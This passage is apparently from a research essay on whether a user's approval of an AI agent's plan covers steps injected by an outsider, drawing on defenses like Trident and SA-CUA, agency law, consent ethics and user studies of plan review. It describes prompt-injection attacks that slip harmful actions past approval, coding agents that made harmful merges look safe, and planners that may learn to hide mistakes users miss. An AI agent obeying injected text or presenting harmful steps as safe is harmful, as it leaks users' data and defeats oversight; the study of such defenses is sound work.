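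This limit is a poor measure of how harmful those sequences are. A median ReplanInject run used between 19 and 26 bits for answers alone, and 19 bits can distinguish more than 500,000 possibilities. Even one bit can cause harm if it selects between a harmless action and a harmful one. Trident therefore also relies on rules that an administrator and a separate model write without seeing the outside text. For example, a rule may allow payments only to accounts in the company's vendor records.

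If an action falls outside the rules for the task but within the administrator's wider limits, Trident asks the user to approve it. The request shows the exact action, with every detail and its integrity label. Approval allows the action only once, and repeating it requires another approval. Approving an action doesn't make the source email trusted, and it cannot authorize anything the administrator has ruled out, such as a payment to an unknown account.

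The researchers simulated a user who granted every request. On ReplanInject, attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of attacked runs, depending on the model. In all 175 successful attacks, the agent had shown the attacker's action to the simulated user, who approved it. Of these attacks, 148 came from tasks in which the outside content determined which actions to take, so the attacker's action looked like one more of those actions.

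They also simulated a user who rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and no attack succeeded. The results show that an attacker has to get past the user in this design, but not how often a real person would say no, because no real people took part. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees cannot stop an attacker from persuading the user to approve.

Tests of FIDES show the trade-off even more clearly. Without approvals, FIDES completed 5.1% of attacked runs with GPT-4.1 and 3.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers let it ask for approval and granted every request, it completed 36.6% with GPT-4.1 and 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but attacks succeeded in 6.5% and 6.0% of runs. Approval made the agent far more useful by allowing actions that its security rules would otherwise have blocked, including some that the attacker wanted.

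### Checking a value against an independent expectation

SA-CUA tries to make endorsement robust without involving the user each time. It operates a computer by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Software covers the untrusted parts of the screen before the planning model sees them. A quarantined model can read those parts and return a specific kind of value, such as an email address or the name of a software package, but the planner cannot see the value yet.

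The agent must endorse such a value before using it in a consequential action. A component that has not seen the value first works out what to expect, using only trusted sources such as the user's instruction, the user's contacts, official documentation or what the planning model already knew. The expectation can be a single value, a short list or a pattern. Ordinary code then compares the value with the expectation and changes the label only if they match.

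For example, a user asks for a Python package that prints colored text, and a forum post recommends one named termcolor. The planner already knows which packages do this, so the code can check the recommended name against them. An attacker who edits the post can make the check fail, which may prevent the agent from finishing, but they cannot get a package of their own choice accepted.

In the event example, a check like this could compare the address in the email with the events agency's address in the user's contacts, and the outsider's address would fail. In the version where the agent misread the colleague's note, the agency's address might be correct and the agent would still be sending the wrong list. Robust endorsement protects against outside influence on the check, but an honest misunderstanding can pass it.

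Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an undefended agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for operating computers. One set of 65 tasks contained injected instructions that presented a harmful action as necessary to finish the user's job.

| Agent | Tasks completed, Qwen3.8-27B | Successful attacks, Qwen3.8-27B | Tasks completed, GPT-5.6-Luna | Successful attacks, GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
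| No defense | 95.4% | 46.2% | 98.5% | 38.5% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 18.5% | 0% | 27.7% | 0% |
| SA-CUA | 86.2% | 0% | 81.5% | 0% |

Another 78 tasks were closer to the event example. In these, the attacker replaced a value the task needed with a harmful one of the same kind, such as the address of someone impersonating a colleague. With Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 50.9% of the tasks and CaMeL-CUA completed 18.8%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, they completed 69.2% and 29.5%. Again, no attack succeeded against either system. Without a defense, the attacker succeeded on 43.6% of the tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 38.5% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

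SA-CUA is still much less useful for ordinary work than the undefended agent. It completed about half of 99 harmless web tasks, while the undefended agent completed more than 90%. Some tasks depend on claims that the agent cannot check independently. For example, if a user wants to buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence that it does.

Other requests are too open for the system to form any expectation. If a user tells SA-CUA to "follow the instructions on screen", it asks the user for more detail. It would probably do the same with "work through the to-do list in this email", which mentions neither an agency nor a guest list.

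A strong model may resist many attacks without such a design. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their harder attacks on two Claude models with Anthropic's standard safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both of which used an email address resembling a colleague's, and sent a sales report to the impersonator. Ten attacks are too few to estimate a rate, but the two failures resemble step seven in that a normal work request led to the wrong person receiving the file.

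### What the user knew beforehand

The laundering argument would go too far if it implied that every approval results from persuasion by the plan. Users know many things that no attacker wrote. The user in the event example may have agreed with the colleague a week ago that an agency would check guests in, and may have the agency's address in their contacts. Before opening the plan, they would then expect it to include sending the guest list to that address. If they find exactly this step and approve the plan, their approval works like SA-CUA's check, because they compared the plan with an expectation it had not influenced.

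For this to work, the plan has to contain the detail that matters. Step seven mentions "the events agency" without an address, so it would match the user's expectation even in the version with the outsider. The expectation also has to be independent of the attacker. A user who skimmed the colleague's email that morning may remember an agency only because of the outsider's line. The user also has to compare the plan with the expectation carefully, because a person may miss a one-letter difference in an address that software would detect.

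Users will rarely have firm expectations about a whole plan. This user may know which room they booked, who the four speakers are and how many people need lunch, but nothing about a deposit for a projector. Their single click could therefore be robust approval of the steps they expected but not of the deposit. If the software then labels the entire plan trusted, it trusts the unfamiliar steps because of what the user knows about the familiar ones. It could instead leave the deposit untrusted and ask about it once the agent knows the amount and the account. The user could then call the colleague, whose answer would not depend on the plan or the email.

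The difficulty is greatest when the user has delegated the most. People often ask an agent to deal with an email because they haven't read it and don't want to. They have few expectations to compare with the plan, and the email determines most of what the plan contains. ReplanInject included three such tasks, in which the user's instruction amounted to "do what this email says". When a simulated user granted every request for approval, attacks on these tasks succeeded in 13.9% to 27.8% of runs, even with Trident's protections.

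## The view that approval covers only what the user understood

A more moderate view is that approval gives the agent permission only for what the user knew they were approving. If the user in the event example thought the guest list would go to a company checking people in at the door, their approval covers sending it to that company, but not to a stranger.

This view is much older than AI agents. Agency law applies a version of it to people whose representatives exceed their instructions, and medical ethics applies one to patients who consent to treatment.

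### Ratification

Agency law concerns people, called principals, who act through representatives, called agents. An agent in this legal sense is a person, so the rules fit an AI agent only by analogy.

If a representative buys something without permission, the principal can approve the purchase afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it gives the purchase the same legal effect as if the representative had been authorized all along. Section 4.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) covers what the principal has to know for ratification to be effective.

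The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explained the rule in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018). Ratification doesn't bind a principal who lacked knowledge of the material facts, unless the principal was aware of lacking it and ratified anyway. It also binds a principal who knew something that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, but ratified without investigating. In one of the official illustrations, a principal knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and ratifies its purchase without inspecting it. The principal is bound by the purchase even if the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring.

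In *Kristensen*, a man who received an unwanted text message advertising loans sued several companies. One of them, Click Media, had a contract with the sender that allowed marketing by text and required the sender to obey the law. The Ninth Circuit held that Click Media had not ratified the unlawful messages, because the company didn't know about them and ordinary text marketing gave it no reason to investigate.

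The Ninth Circuit was less forgiving in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), where it held that a reasonable jury could find the owner of some student loans liable for its debt collectors' calls. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2019), the owner's audits had indicated that collectors might be breaking the law, but the owner stayed silent and accepted the benefits of their work.

Step seven, sending the guest list to the events agency, looks more like the text marketing case than the case of the worrying audits. Many events have an agency, so the wording of the step alone would not lead most users to investigate. A user who knows that their company never hires agencies has less excuse for not investigating.

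Ratification also has to be specific. DeMott's *Ratification* describes an injured motorist whose lawyer settled his claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The motorist recovered the same amount from a fund run by the state bar. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but the court found this unclear without further facts. Nothing he signed had stated that taking the money would count as approving the settlement.

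A user, however, approves a plan before the agent carries it out, so the approval grants authority rather than ratifying something already done. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a representative has authority if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act. An agent that showed the user step seven and got a yes might well meet this standard, even if the user had misunderstood the step.

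The law becomes stricter if the act would otherwise breach the representative's duty of loyalty, for example by passing on confidential information for a third party's purposes. Consent then excuses the act only if the representative has disclosed all the material facts they know or should know. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes full disclosure followed by knowing assent as something that "cleanses" a disloyal act. In the version with the outsider, the agent has the outside address and has read the pasted message that the request came from. If the stricter rule applied, the user's yes to step seven would count only if the agent had shown them those facts.

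### Two senses of informed consent

A patient's signature on a hospital form doesn't show that the patient decided anything. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two meanings of "informed consent" that people often confuse.

Consent to medical treatment can mean either autonomous authorization or effective consent. Patients autonomously authorize a treatment if they do so intentionally, with substantial understanding and without others substantially controlling the decision. Effective consent is consent that satisfies the rules of an institution or a legal system.

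Autonomous authorization and effective authorization can each occur without the other. In one example, a nineteen-year-old named Carol agrees to give a kidney to her twin sister. She is well informed and has thought about it for years, but the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one, so her authorization is autonomous but not effective. The reverse can happen under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp describe. It treats a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient didn't.

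Clicking "Approve plan" is like signing a consent form. The click satisfies the software's rule whether the user studied all ten steps or only wanted to close the window. Whether the user also authorized the plan autonomously depends on what they understood and what influenced them.

Authorizing is also more than going along with something. A patient who defers to a doctor may agree to a treatment without treating the decision as their own to make. A user who approves a plan because they assume the agent knows best may be doing much the same.

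However, the user doesn't have to have thought of the plan. Faden and Beauchamp write that for autonomous authorization it is "a matter of indifference where or how the proposal being authorized originates". Their view differs from the concern about laundering, which is entirely about where the step came from. On their account, a user can fully authorize a step proposed by a colleague, a supplier or even a stranger, as long as the user understands what it involves.

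### The scope of consent

Neither account specifies exactly which action a yes covers. Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that this depends on what the two people successfully communicated.

In one hypothetical case, a doctor asks a patient named Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm for a biopsy. Vincent pictures the thin needle used for drawing blood. The biopsy needle is much larger, and he would have refused if he had known.

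- If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the large one, even though he pictured something else.
- If he took it to mean a thin needle and the doctor meant any medical needle, he has consented only to a thin one.
- If he meant a thin needle and she meant the large one, they have failed to communicate and he has consented to nothing.

His consent therefore covers what both of them meant, even if he pictures the procedure incorrectly or doesn't understand every risk.

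Withholding information can still make consent invalid, but Millum and Bromwich explain this without requiring the person to understand the missing fact. Suppose a doctor running a drug trial knows about a serious risk and keeps quiet so that a patient will enroll. The doctor has taken illegitimate control of the patient's decision, so the consent is invalid. If nobody knows about the risk, the patient is just as ignorant, but nobody is using that ignorance to control them, so the consent is valid. Bromwich and Millum's *Lies, Control, and Consent* likewise traces the problem with deception to what the other person discloses.

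This explanation doesn't quite fit the outsider's version of step seven, where the agent asking for approval isn't the deceiver, because the outsider has fooled it too. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty 2020) offers an account that fits better. In its example, a medic finds a refugee trapped in rubble and can move them only at a 50% risk of paralysis. They share no language, so the medic gestures, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has hidden nothing, but Dougherty argues that the consent is invalid because the refugee doesn't know about the main risk or the alternatives. Similarly, the agent may have been honest with a user who didn't know that the guest list was going to a stranger.

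### Step seven under each account

The accounts give these answers if the user read step seven before approving it:

| Does approval cover the step? | The colleague asked for the guest list | The agent misread the colleague's note | An outsider planted the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification, by analogy | Yes | Probably not, if the user assumed the colleague had asked for it | No, unless the user had reason to investigate |
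| Autonomous authorization | Yes, with substantial understanding | Depends on whether the user had to know why the step was there | No |
| Shared meaning | Yes | Yes | No |

All three accounts agree that the user's approval doesn't cover sending the list in the outsider's version, but for different reasons. Under the ratification rule, the user didn't know who would receive the list, which is a material fact. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, the user didn't substantially understand the step, and the outsider had manipulated the decision. On the shared-meaning account, the user took "the events agency" to mean a company working on the event, so the approval covers sending the list only to such a company.

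The case of the agent's honest mistake is harder to judge. The plan correctly said that the guest list would go to the agency, the user and the agent understood those words the same way, and the agent hid nothing. According to Millum and Bromwich's account, the user gave valid consent and may simply regret it. But the user may have approved the step only because they assumed the colleague had asked for it. In agency law, a false assumption like that could easily concern a material fact.

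The shared-meaning account seems right that the user gave permission here, since they knew which list would go to whom and could have refused. But sending the list did not serve the user's purposes. The step was based on a misreading of what the colleague needed, so the user had no reason to want it.

### If most users understand too little

One objection to the moderate view is that it may invalidate most real approvals. Dougherty raises the same problem in medicine, where patients regularly fail to understand basic facts their doctors have told them. If valid consent requires patients to understand everything doctors must disclose, malpractice is widespread. And if no practical reform could ensure that patients understand, requiring them to would prevent a lot of valuable treatment. Similarly, an agent might never be able to start if the user had to understand every detail of its plan.

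One reply is that people can be responsible for their own ignorance. Dougherty argues that if a doctor properly discloses a fact and the patient chooses not to learn it, the patient's ignorance doesn't invalidate the consent. Patients who try to understand a fact and fail can also sometimes accept the risk, provided they know roughly how likely and how bad the possible outcomes are. So a user who skips the line in a plan about ordering lunch for forty people has still approved that order.

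This reply also helps with the agent's honest mistake. If the user skimmed step seven and missed the word "guest", the agent can fairly point out that the word was there. The reply doesn't help with the outsider's version, because the plan never showed the outsider's address, so the user can't have chosen to ignore it.

The ratification rule seems to treat users who approve a plan without reading any of it more harshly than careful users, because those who skip the plan know that they don't know what they are approving. That may be fair when deciding who pays for an unwanted lunch, but it would be strange to conclude that users give broader permission by not reading the plan than by reading it carefully.

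Dougherty's discussion of surprises suggests a limit to what approval covers. If Cameron agrees to let Taylor surprise them, Cameron has probably consented to the kinds of things people ordinarily mean by a surprise. If Taylor then punches Cameron, Cameron can reasonably complain that they didn't agree to that. Similarly, a user who approves a plan for a customer event without reading it has agreed to the usual chores, but not to giving the guests' names to a stranger.

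Another difficulty is that understanding comes in degrees, so any line between enough and too little will be partly arbitrary. But the line can differ from step to step. Dougherty notes that choosing to get a tattoo requires a different degree of sobriety from choosing to ride a roller coaster. Likewise, a rough understanding may be enough to approve a calendar entry but not to approve sending out personal data.

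Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial, not full, understanding. They also suggest comparing consent rules with one another rather than requiring that a fixed percentage of the resulting consents, such as 80%, be autonomous. Other things being equal, one rule is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer consents that aren't autonomous. Designers of agents could compare approval screens in the same way without first settling exactly how much a user must understand.

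### What a security check can observe

The most practical objection is that software sees only the click and not what the user understood.

In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger (2019) argues that consent has to be observable to serve its purpose. In a world without consent, a surgeon named Beth may operate on Arnold only if he really wants the operation. Arnold asks her to operate, but he may be insincere or mistaken about what he wants. If he is, operating would seriously wrong him, so Beth might reasonably refuse. Consent solves this problem by letting Arnold take on the risk that he is wrong about what he wants. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent must ordinarily be enough, whatever the person privately intended, though there are strict limits on which behavior counts as communicating it.

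An AI agent could never safely act if its permission depended on facts about the user's mind that it could never check. Hospitals have the same difficulty with patients. Bair (2026) observes in *Grammar of ‘understanding’ in informed consent* that hospitals generally presume that a patient who has received adequate information has understood it. An agent needs a similar presumption about its user.

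Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* proposes that consent covers an action only if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that the person meant to permit it, according to *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022). This includes evidence that a properly careful person would have looked for and found. If a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, for example, the doctor should take extra steps to make sure the patient means it.

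Ichikawa objects that consent shouldn't depend on how confident the doctor is about what the patient meant. On Dougherty's principle, if the doctor investigated how the patient speaks and became confident that they meant to agree, the biopsy would come within the patient's consent, although the patient had done nothing new. Ichikawa thinks that the patient had either consented or not from the start, and that the doctor has a separate duty to check. A software designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on both accounts an agent with serious doubts about what the user meant should ask before acting.

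The software does have one useful piece of evidence, which is a record of what it showed the user. If the address wasn't on the screen, the user can't have learned it from the plan. A security check could therefore treat approval as covering only the details that the plan displayed, and ask about the address before the list goes out. (Whether the agent later does what the screen described is a separate problem.)

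This rule would give wrong results in both directions. A user who already had the right address in mind would get an unnecessary question. The rule would also allow the agent's honest mistake, because the words "guest list" were on the screen. The text on the screen limits what the user could have learned from the plan, but it doesn't show that they learned it.

### Permitting a step and adopting its purpose

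People can permit something without wanting it to happen. Bolinger gives the example of a host who lets someone they dislike come to a party. Ichikawa similarly distinguishes giving permission from giving a directive. Wanting someone to enter your apartment is different from wanting to release them from their duty to stay out.

Approving a plan could mean wanting it done or merely not objecting to it. A user who types "send the agency the guest list today" is telling the agent what they want done, but a user who clicks a button to approve ten steps the agent wrote may want some of them done and merely have no objection to the rest.

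The difference matters most when a step fails. Suppose the agent emails the guest list and the email bounces. If the user only permitted that email, the agent should report the problem and stop. If getting the list to the agency has become the user's own goal, the agent has a reason to try another way, such as looking for another address or sharing the file through a link. In the version with the outsider, each of these attempts would help the outsider.

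This suggests a way to keep much of the first view without its main danger. The user can validly permit each step while the goal behind it still belongs to whoever came up with it. Authorization doesn't depend on where a proposal came from, so for step seven the software can record that the user permitted one email and that the idea came from text in the colleague's message. *Trident* already treats approval somewhat like this, since a yes there allows one exact action once and leaves the source untrusted.

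Agency law is wary of partial approval. DeMott explains that most legal systems don't let a principal keep the attractive parts of a deal and drop the rest at the other party's expense. That rule doesn't seem to rule out approving only some of the ten steps, because they are mostly separate dealings with different people. The caterer, for example, loses nothing if the user's approval covers the lunch but not the guest list.

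Defenders of the first view could reply that people often adopt other people's goals. Once the user has read about the projector, they may want it there as much as the colleague does. That is true, and the user can say so. But a click approving a list of ten steps is weak evidence that the user has adopted the goal behind each one, particularly for a step they had never thought about before.

Treating approval as permission alone makes the agent less useful. If the payment page for the projector is down, the agent has to ask before paying another way, even though the user would probably have been happy for it to do so. This approach also leaves some of the danger in place. If the user mistakes the outsider's address on the screen for the agency's and approves a single email, the agent can still give away the whole list.

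## Do people notice when a plan is wrong?

The three views would rarely conflict in practice if users caught bad steps before approving them. A user who realized that step seven would send the guest list to a stranger would delete the step, and nobody would need to ask whose it was. Several experiments have measured how often people catch mistakes like this, though none matches the event example exactly.

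### Trust in sound and flawed plans

The most direct evidence comes from He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 248 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and gave them six everyday tasks to do with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation, so it moved no real money and booked no real flights. Three of the plans were sound and three had a flaw:

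- **Currency exchange.** The task was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both under one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.
- **Credit card payment.** The task gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for finding the full number.
- **TV repair.** The plan ended with an extra step that didn't match anything the agent could do.

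A tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step. Only about half of the participants could edit the plans. Within each half, some participants could correct the agent's actions as it worked, while the rest let it run automatically. Everyone answered a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

He and colleagues report how often this trust was justified, meaning that a participant trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. For a flawed plan, subtracting that figure from 100% gives the share of people who trusted it. The table shows this share for the two groups that could not edit plans, because the other participants might have changed the plans they were judging.

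| Task | Plan | Trusted it (automatic execution) | Trusted it (could correct actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 80% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 89% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 97% |
| Alarms | Sound | 94% | 97% |
| Flights | Sound | 87% | 84% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 81% |

On average, 87% of these participants trusted the flawed plans, and the same share trusted the sound ones. The exact match is a coincidence, since trust in individual plans ranged from 79% to 97%, but participants showed no sign of trusting the sound plans more. Across all four groups, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

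### How much a yes tells the software

Suppose that one plan in ten has a flaw, and that users approve plans as often as these participants trusted them. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an approved plan is flawed:

P(flaw | yes) = P(yes | flaw) × P(flaw) / [P(yes | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(yes | sound) × P(sound)]

= (0.87 × 0.10) / (0.87 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.90) = 0.10

At the same rates, users reviewing 1,000 plans would approve 87 of the 100 flawed ones and 783 of the 900 sound ones. Flawed plans would make up 87 of the 870 approved and 13 of the 130 rejected, which is one in ten in both groups, the same as before the review.

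If software changes a plan's label from untrusted to trusted when the user approves it, the plan is still just as likely to be wrong as it was before the user looked at it. If users approved only half of the flawed plans, the chance that an approved plan is flawed would fall to 6%. To lower it to about 1%, they would have to reject 92 of the 100 flawed plans while still approving as many sound ones.

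The study is weaker evidence about real approvals than this calculation might suggest. Participants worked on tasks someone else had made up, for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result. They answered a question about trust instead of pressing an approval button. All three flawed plans came from tasks people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so it is hard to separate the effect of the flaw from the effect of the task. Participants generally trusted a plan less when they saw more risk, so one might expect the riskier tasks to have made them more suspicious.

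The flaws were also technical. The agent got the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs despite the missing step in the credit card plan, so many of the people who trusted that plan were right about the outcome. Trust in the currency plan is harder to excuse, because no run succeeded unless someone edited the plan. Yet more than 80% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

### What editing changed

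The first view relies partly on the user's ability to strike out any step. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Yet average plan quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.8 in the groups that could not edit and 3.6 and 3.7 in the groups that could.

Editing raised the currency plan's average score from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other. But only 10% and 13% of runs with that plan ended correctly, so most participants had not made the repair the task needed. The three sound plans got worse, falling from perfect scores of 5.0 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8.

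An edited plan may still be more the user's own, because the user put some thought into it and supplied part of the content, but that doesn't make it a better plan. Many people who can edit a plan will also leave it alone. One participant mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine", while admitting that a couple had clearly needed more work.

### Rejected plans in Claude Code

People who use an agent for their own work seem more critical of its plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

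That is plausible, but a rejection rate doesn't measure how often users detect flaws. A programmer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind about the task. Suppose again that 10 plans in 100 are flawed, and that users reject 39. If they reject all 10 flawed plans and 29 sound ones, every plan they approve is sound. But if all 39 rejected plans are sound, 10 of the 61 approved plans are flawed. That is about 16%, compared with 10% if nobody had reviewed the plans.

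The 3% figure for permission prompts is just as hard to interpret. Most of the commands that Claude Code asks about are probably safe, so careful and careless users alike would approve nearly all of them. Telling the two apart requires seeing how they respond to a command known to be dangerous.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic showed such a command to 1,053 paid testers. A research company had recruited them for what looked like an ordinary coding study, and they were not working on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm.

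The testers stopped 143 of the commands. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937, including 800 that the tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Testers also did worse as the session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

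A rough calculation shows that an approval of this kind is only weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose that reviewers reject 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and 3% of safe ones, which is about how often Claude Code users reject prompts in general. If one command in ten were dangerous, an approval would reduce the chance of danger only from 10% to 9%. An approval given after 50 prompts would reduce it only to 9.8%. A rejection would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance of danger to about a third. The rejection rates come from two different groups of people, and dangerous commands are surely much rarer than one in ten in ordinary work. But the results suggest that software should give more weight to a user's rejection than to an approval.

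Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it makes the classifier that did so well and published the test while announcing that auto mode would become the default. Willison found it believable that people stop paying attention when they have to keep confirming actions, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

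Anthropic's data from real work supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and flagged sessions are unusual by definition.

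None of this measures how well people review plans. A plan interrupts the user once, while an agent can send dozens of permission prompts, so the drop from 17% to 5% may have no equivalent for plans. On the other hand, the tester could read the dangerous command on the screen, whereas the outsider's address in the event example doesn't appear in the plan.

### Checking finished code

People who check an agent's finished work can do things that people reading a plan cannot, such as run the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two it had a "silent defect", a fault that the checks did not reveal.

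The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking users how sure they are before accepting their approval would therefore reveal little about whether they had missed a defect.

Almost everyone did some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the required automatic check, but the number falls at each later stage:

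| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one additional check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

(Two more participants fixed a defect by another route, such as reading through the code.)

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal the error. Testing one charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

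Reading the ten-step plan a second time could not expose the outsider. The user would have to ask where the list is going, get the address, and compare it with one they already trust, and the plan gives them no particular reason to do this.

Experience helped, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Feedback may have helped too. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, though practice could explain some of that improvement. Users of real agents may never get such feedback. For example, a guest list can reach an outsider without anyone at the company finding out.

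The effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. If it holds up, users of an agent that usually writes good plans would soon stop expecting bad ones.

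### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

The results are more encouraging when a person watches an agent work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied web pages that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, for example with a pre-ticked box or a condition buried in long terms. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on another eight. The participants watched recordings of Operator and could stop a task if they disagreed with what it was doing.

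People avoided ten of the sixteen kinds of manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone. They did equally well on four kinds and worse on two. Some of the improvements were large. For example, 80% of people supervising avoided harmful default settings, compared with 33% of those working alone.

However, participants often avoided a trap without identifying the manipulation, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of their answers when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at what the agent had selected. One said of a shopping task, "I did not even see other ones."

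A plan can narrow attention in the same way. The user considers whether the ten listed steps are reasonable and may not think about what the list leaves out. The manipulation most like step seven, which hid relevant information from the visitor, was also among the hardest to catch. People working alone avoided it 20% of the time, and people supervising avoided it 33% of the time. Each percentage comes from about a dozen people or fewer.

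Tang and colleagues also found that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. Operator asked only at sensitive moments, which may explain why they paid attention to its requests while Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, though the tasks and participants also differed.

### Plans that are easy to check

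People can judge a plan fairly well if it contains everything they need. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 people plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. The rules were simple, and a patient reader could follow every ball from start to finish. One planner, a language model, got one of its two plans right. Participants judged an average of 1.52 of those two plans correctly, compared with 1 for guessing.

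Participants in this study trusted the better planner more, unlike those in the study by He and colleagues. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the language model at 3.97 and in a conventional planner that was always right at 5.68. They had some help, because they learned whether the first plan had worked before they rated the second.

In another part of the experiment, participants read an accurate explanation of whether the plan worked and, if not, what was wrong with it. Their score rose to 1.76 out of two, so about one judgment in eight was still wrong after they had effectively seen the answer. When participants could ask the language model to revise its plan, they trusted it slightly more and judged its plans slightly less accurately (1.38), but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

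People were even better at noticing wrong plans in an earlier experiment, from 2023. Researchers asked 48 people to solve a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks and showed them a plan by GPT-4, an OpenAI model that solved only about a third of such puzzles. Most of the plans were therefore probably wrong, yet only three people accepted a wrong one. The instructions had warned participants that the AI made mistakes, and a wrong answer cost them money. They also had to hand in their own plan, which gave them a reason to work through the puzzle.

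Someone approving a plan for a customer event is unlikely to be as vigilant. In the puzzle, the goal and rules are written down, and a wrong step visibly fails. Whether step seven of the event plan is wrong depends on what the colleague meant and who owns an email address, and the plan includes neither fact. Agents have also improved a lot since 2023, so users now see fewer of the obvious mistakes that kept those participants alert.

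### Why the averages may overstate protection

All these experiments average over a set of mistakes, and in most of them nobody designed the mistakes to get past a particular reader. An attacker can choose the kind of step that people are worst at catching. In the programming study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. If an attacker could choose between those two kinds of defect, the 8% would be a better guide to how well the user is protected than the overall 39%.

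Attackers can also try more than once. If a user had a 90% chance of catching each injected step, independently of the others, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten got through. In reality, catching the first might make the user more careful, at least for a while.

An agent can unintentionally make a bad step more convincing. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), three coding agents that had misread an attacker's text asked for approval to merge harmful code, and the reasoning they showed the user made the merge look safe. The agent does something similar in the ten-step plan when it rewrites the outsider's request in the same plain style as the colleague's.

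Faults were also far more common in these experiments than they probably are in ordinary use. Half of the plans for everyday tasks were flawed, and so was the agent's code in four of the six programming tasks. Such frequent mistakes give people good reason to keep checking. Successful prompt injection is now unusual, so a user might approve hundreds of harmless plans before seeing one with an injected step.

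Training may widen the gap. Developers commonly train language models on human judgments of their output, and Chen and colleagues warn that this can favor appealing plans over correct ones. A planner trained on users' approval will learn to avoid the mistakes they notice, but it gets no such signal about the mistakes they miss.

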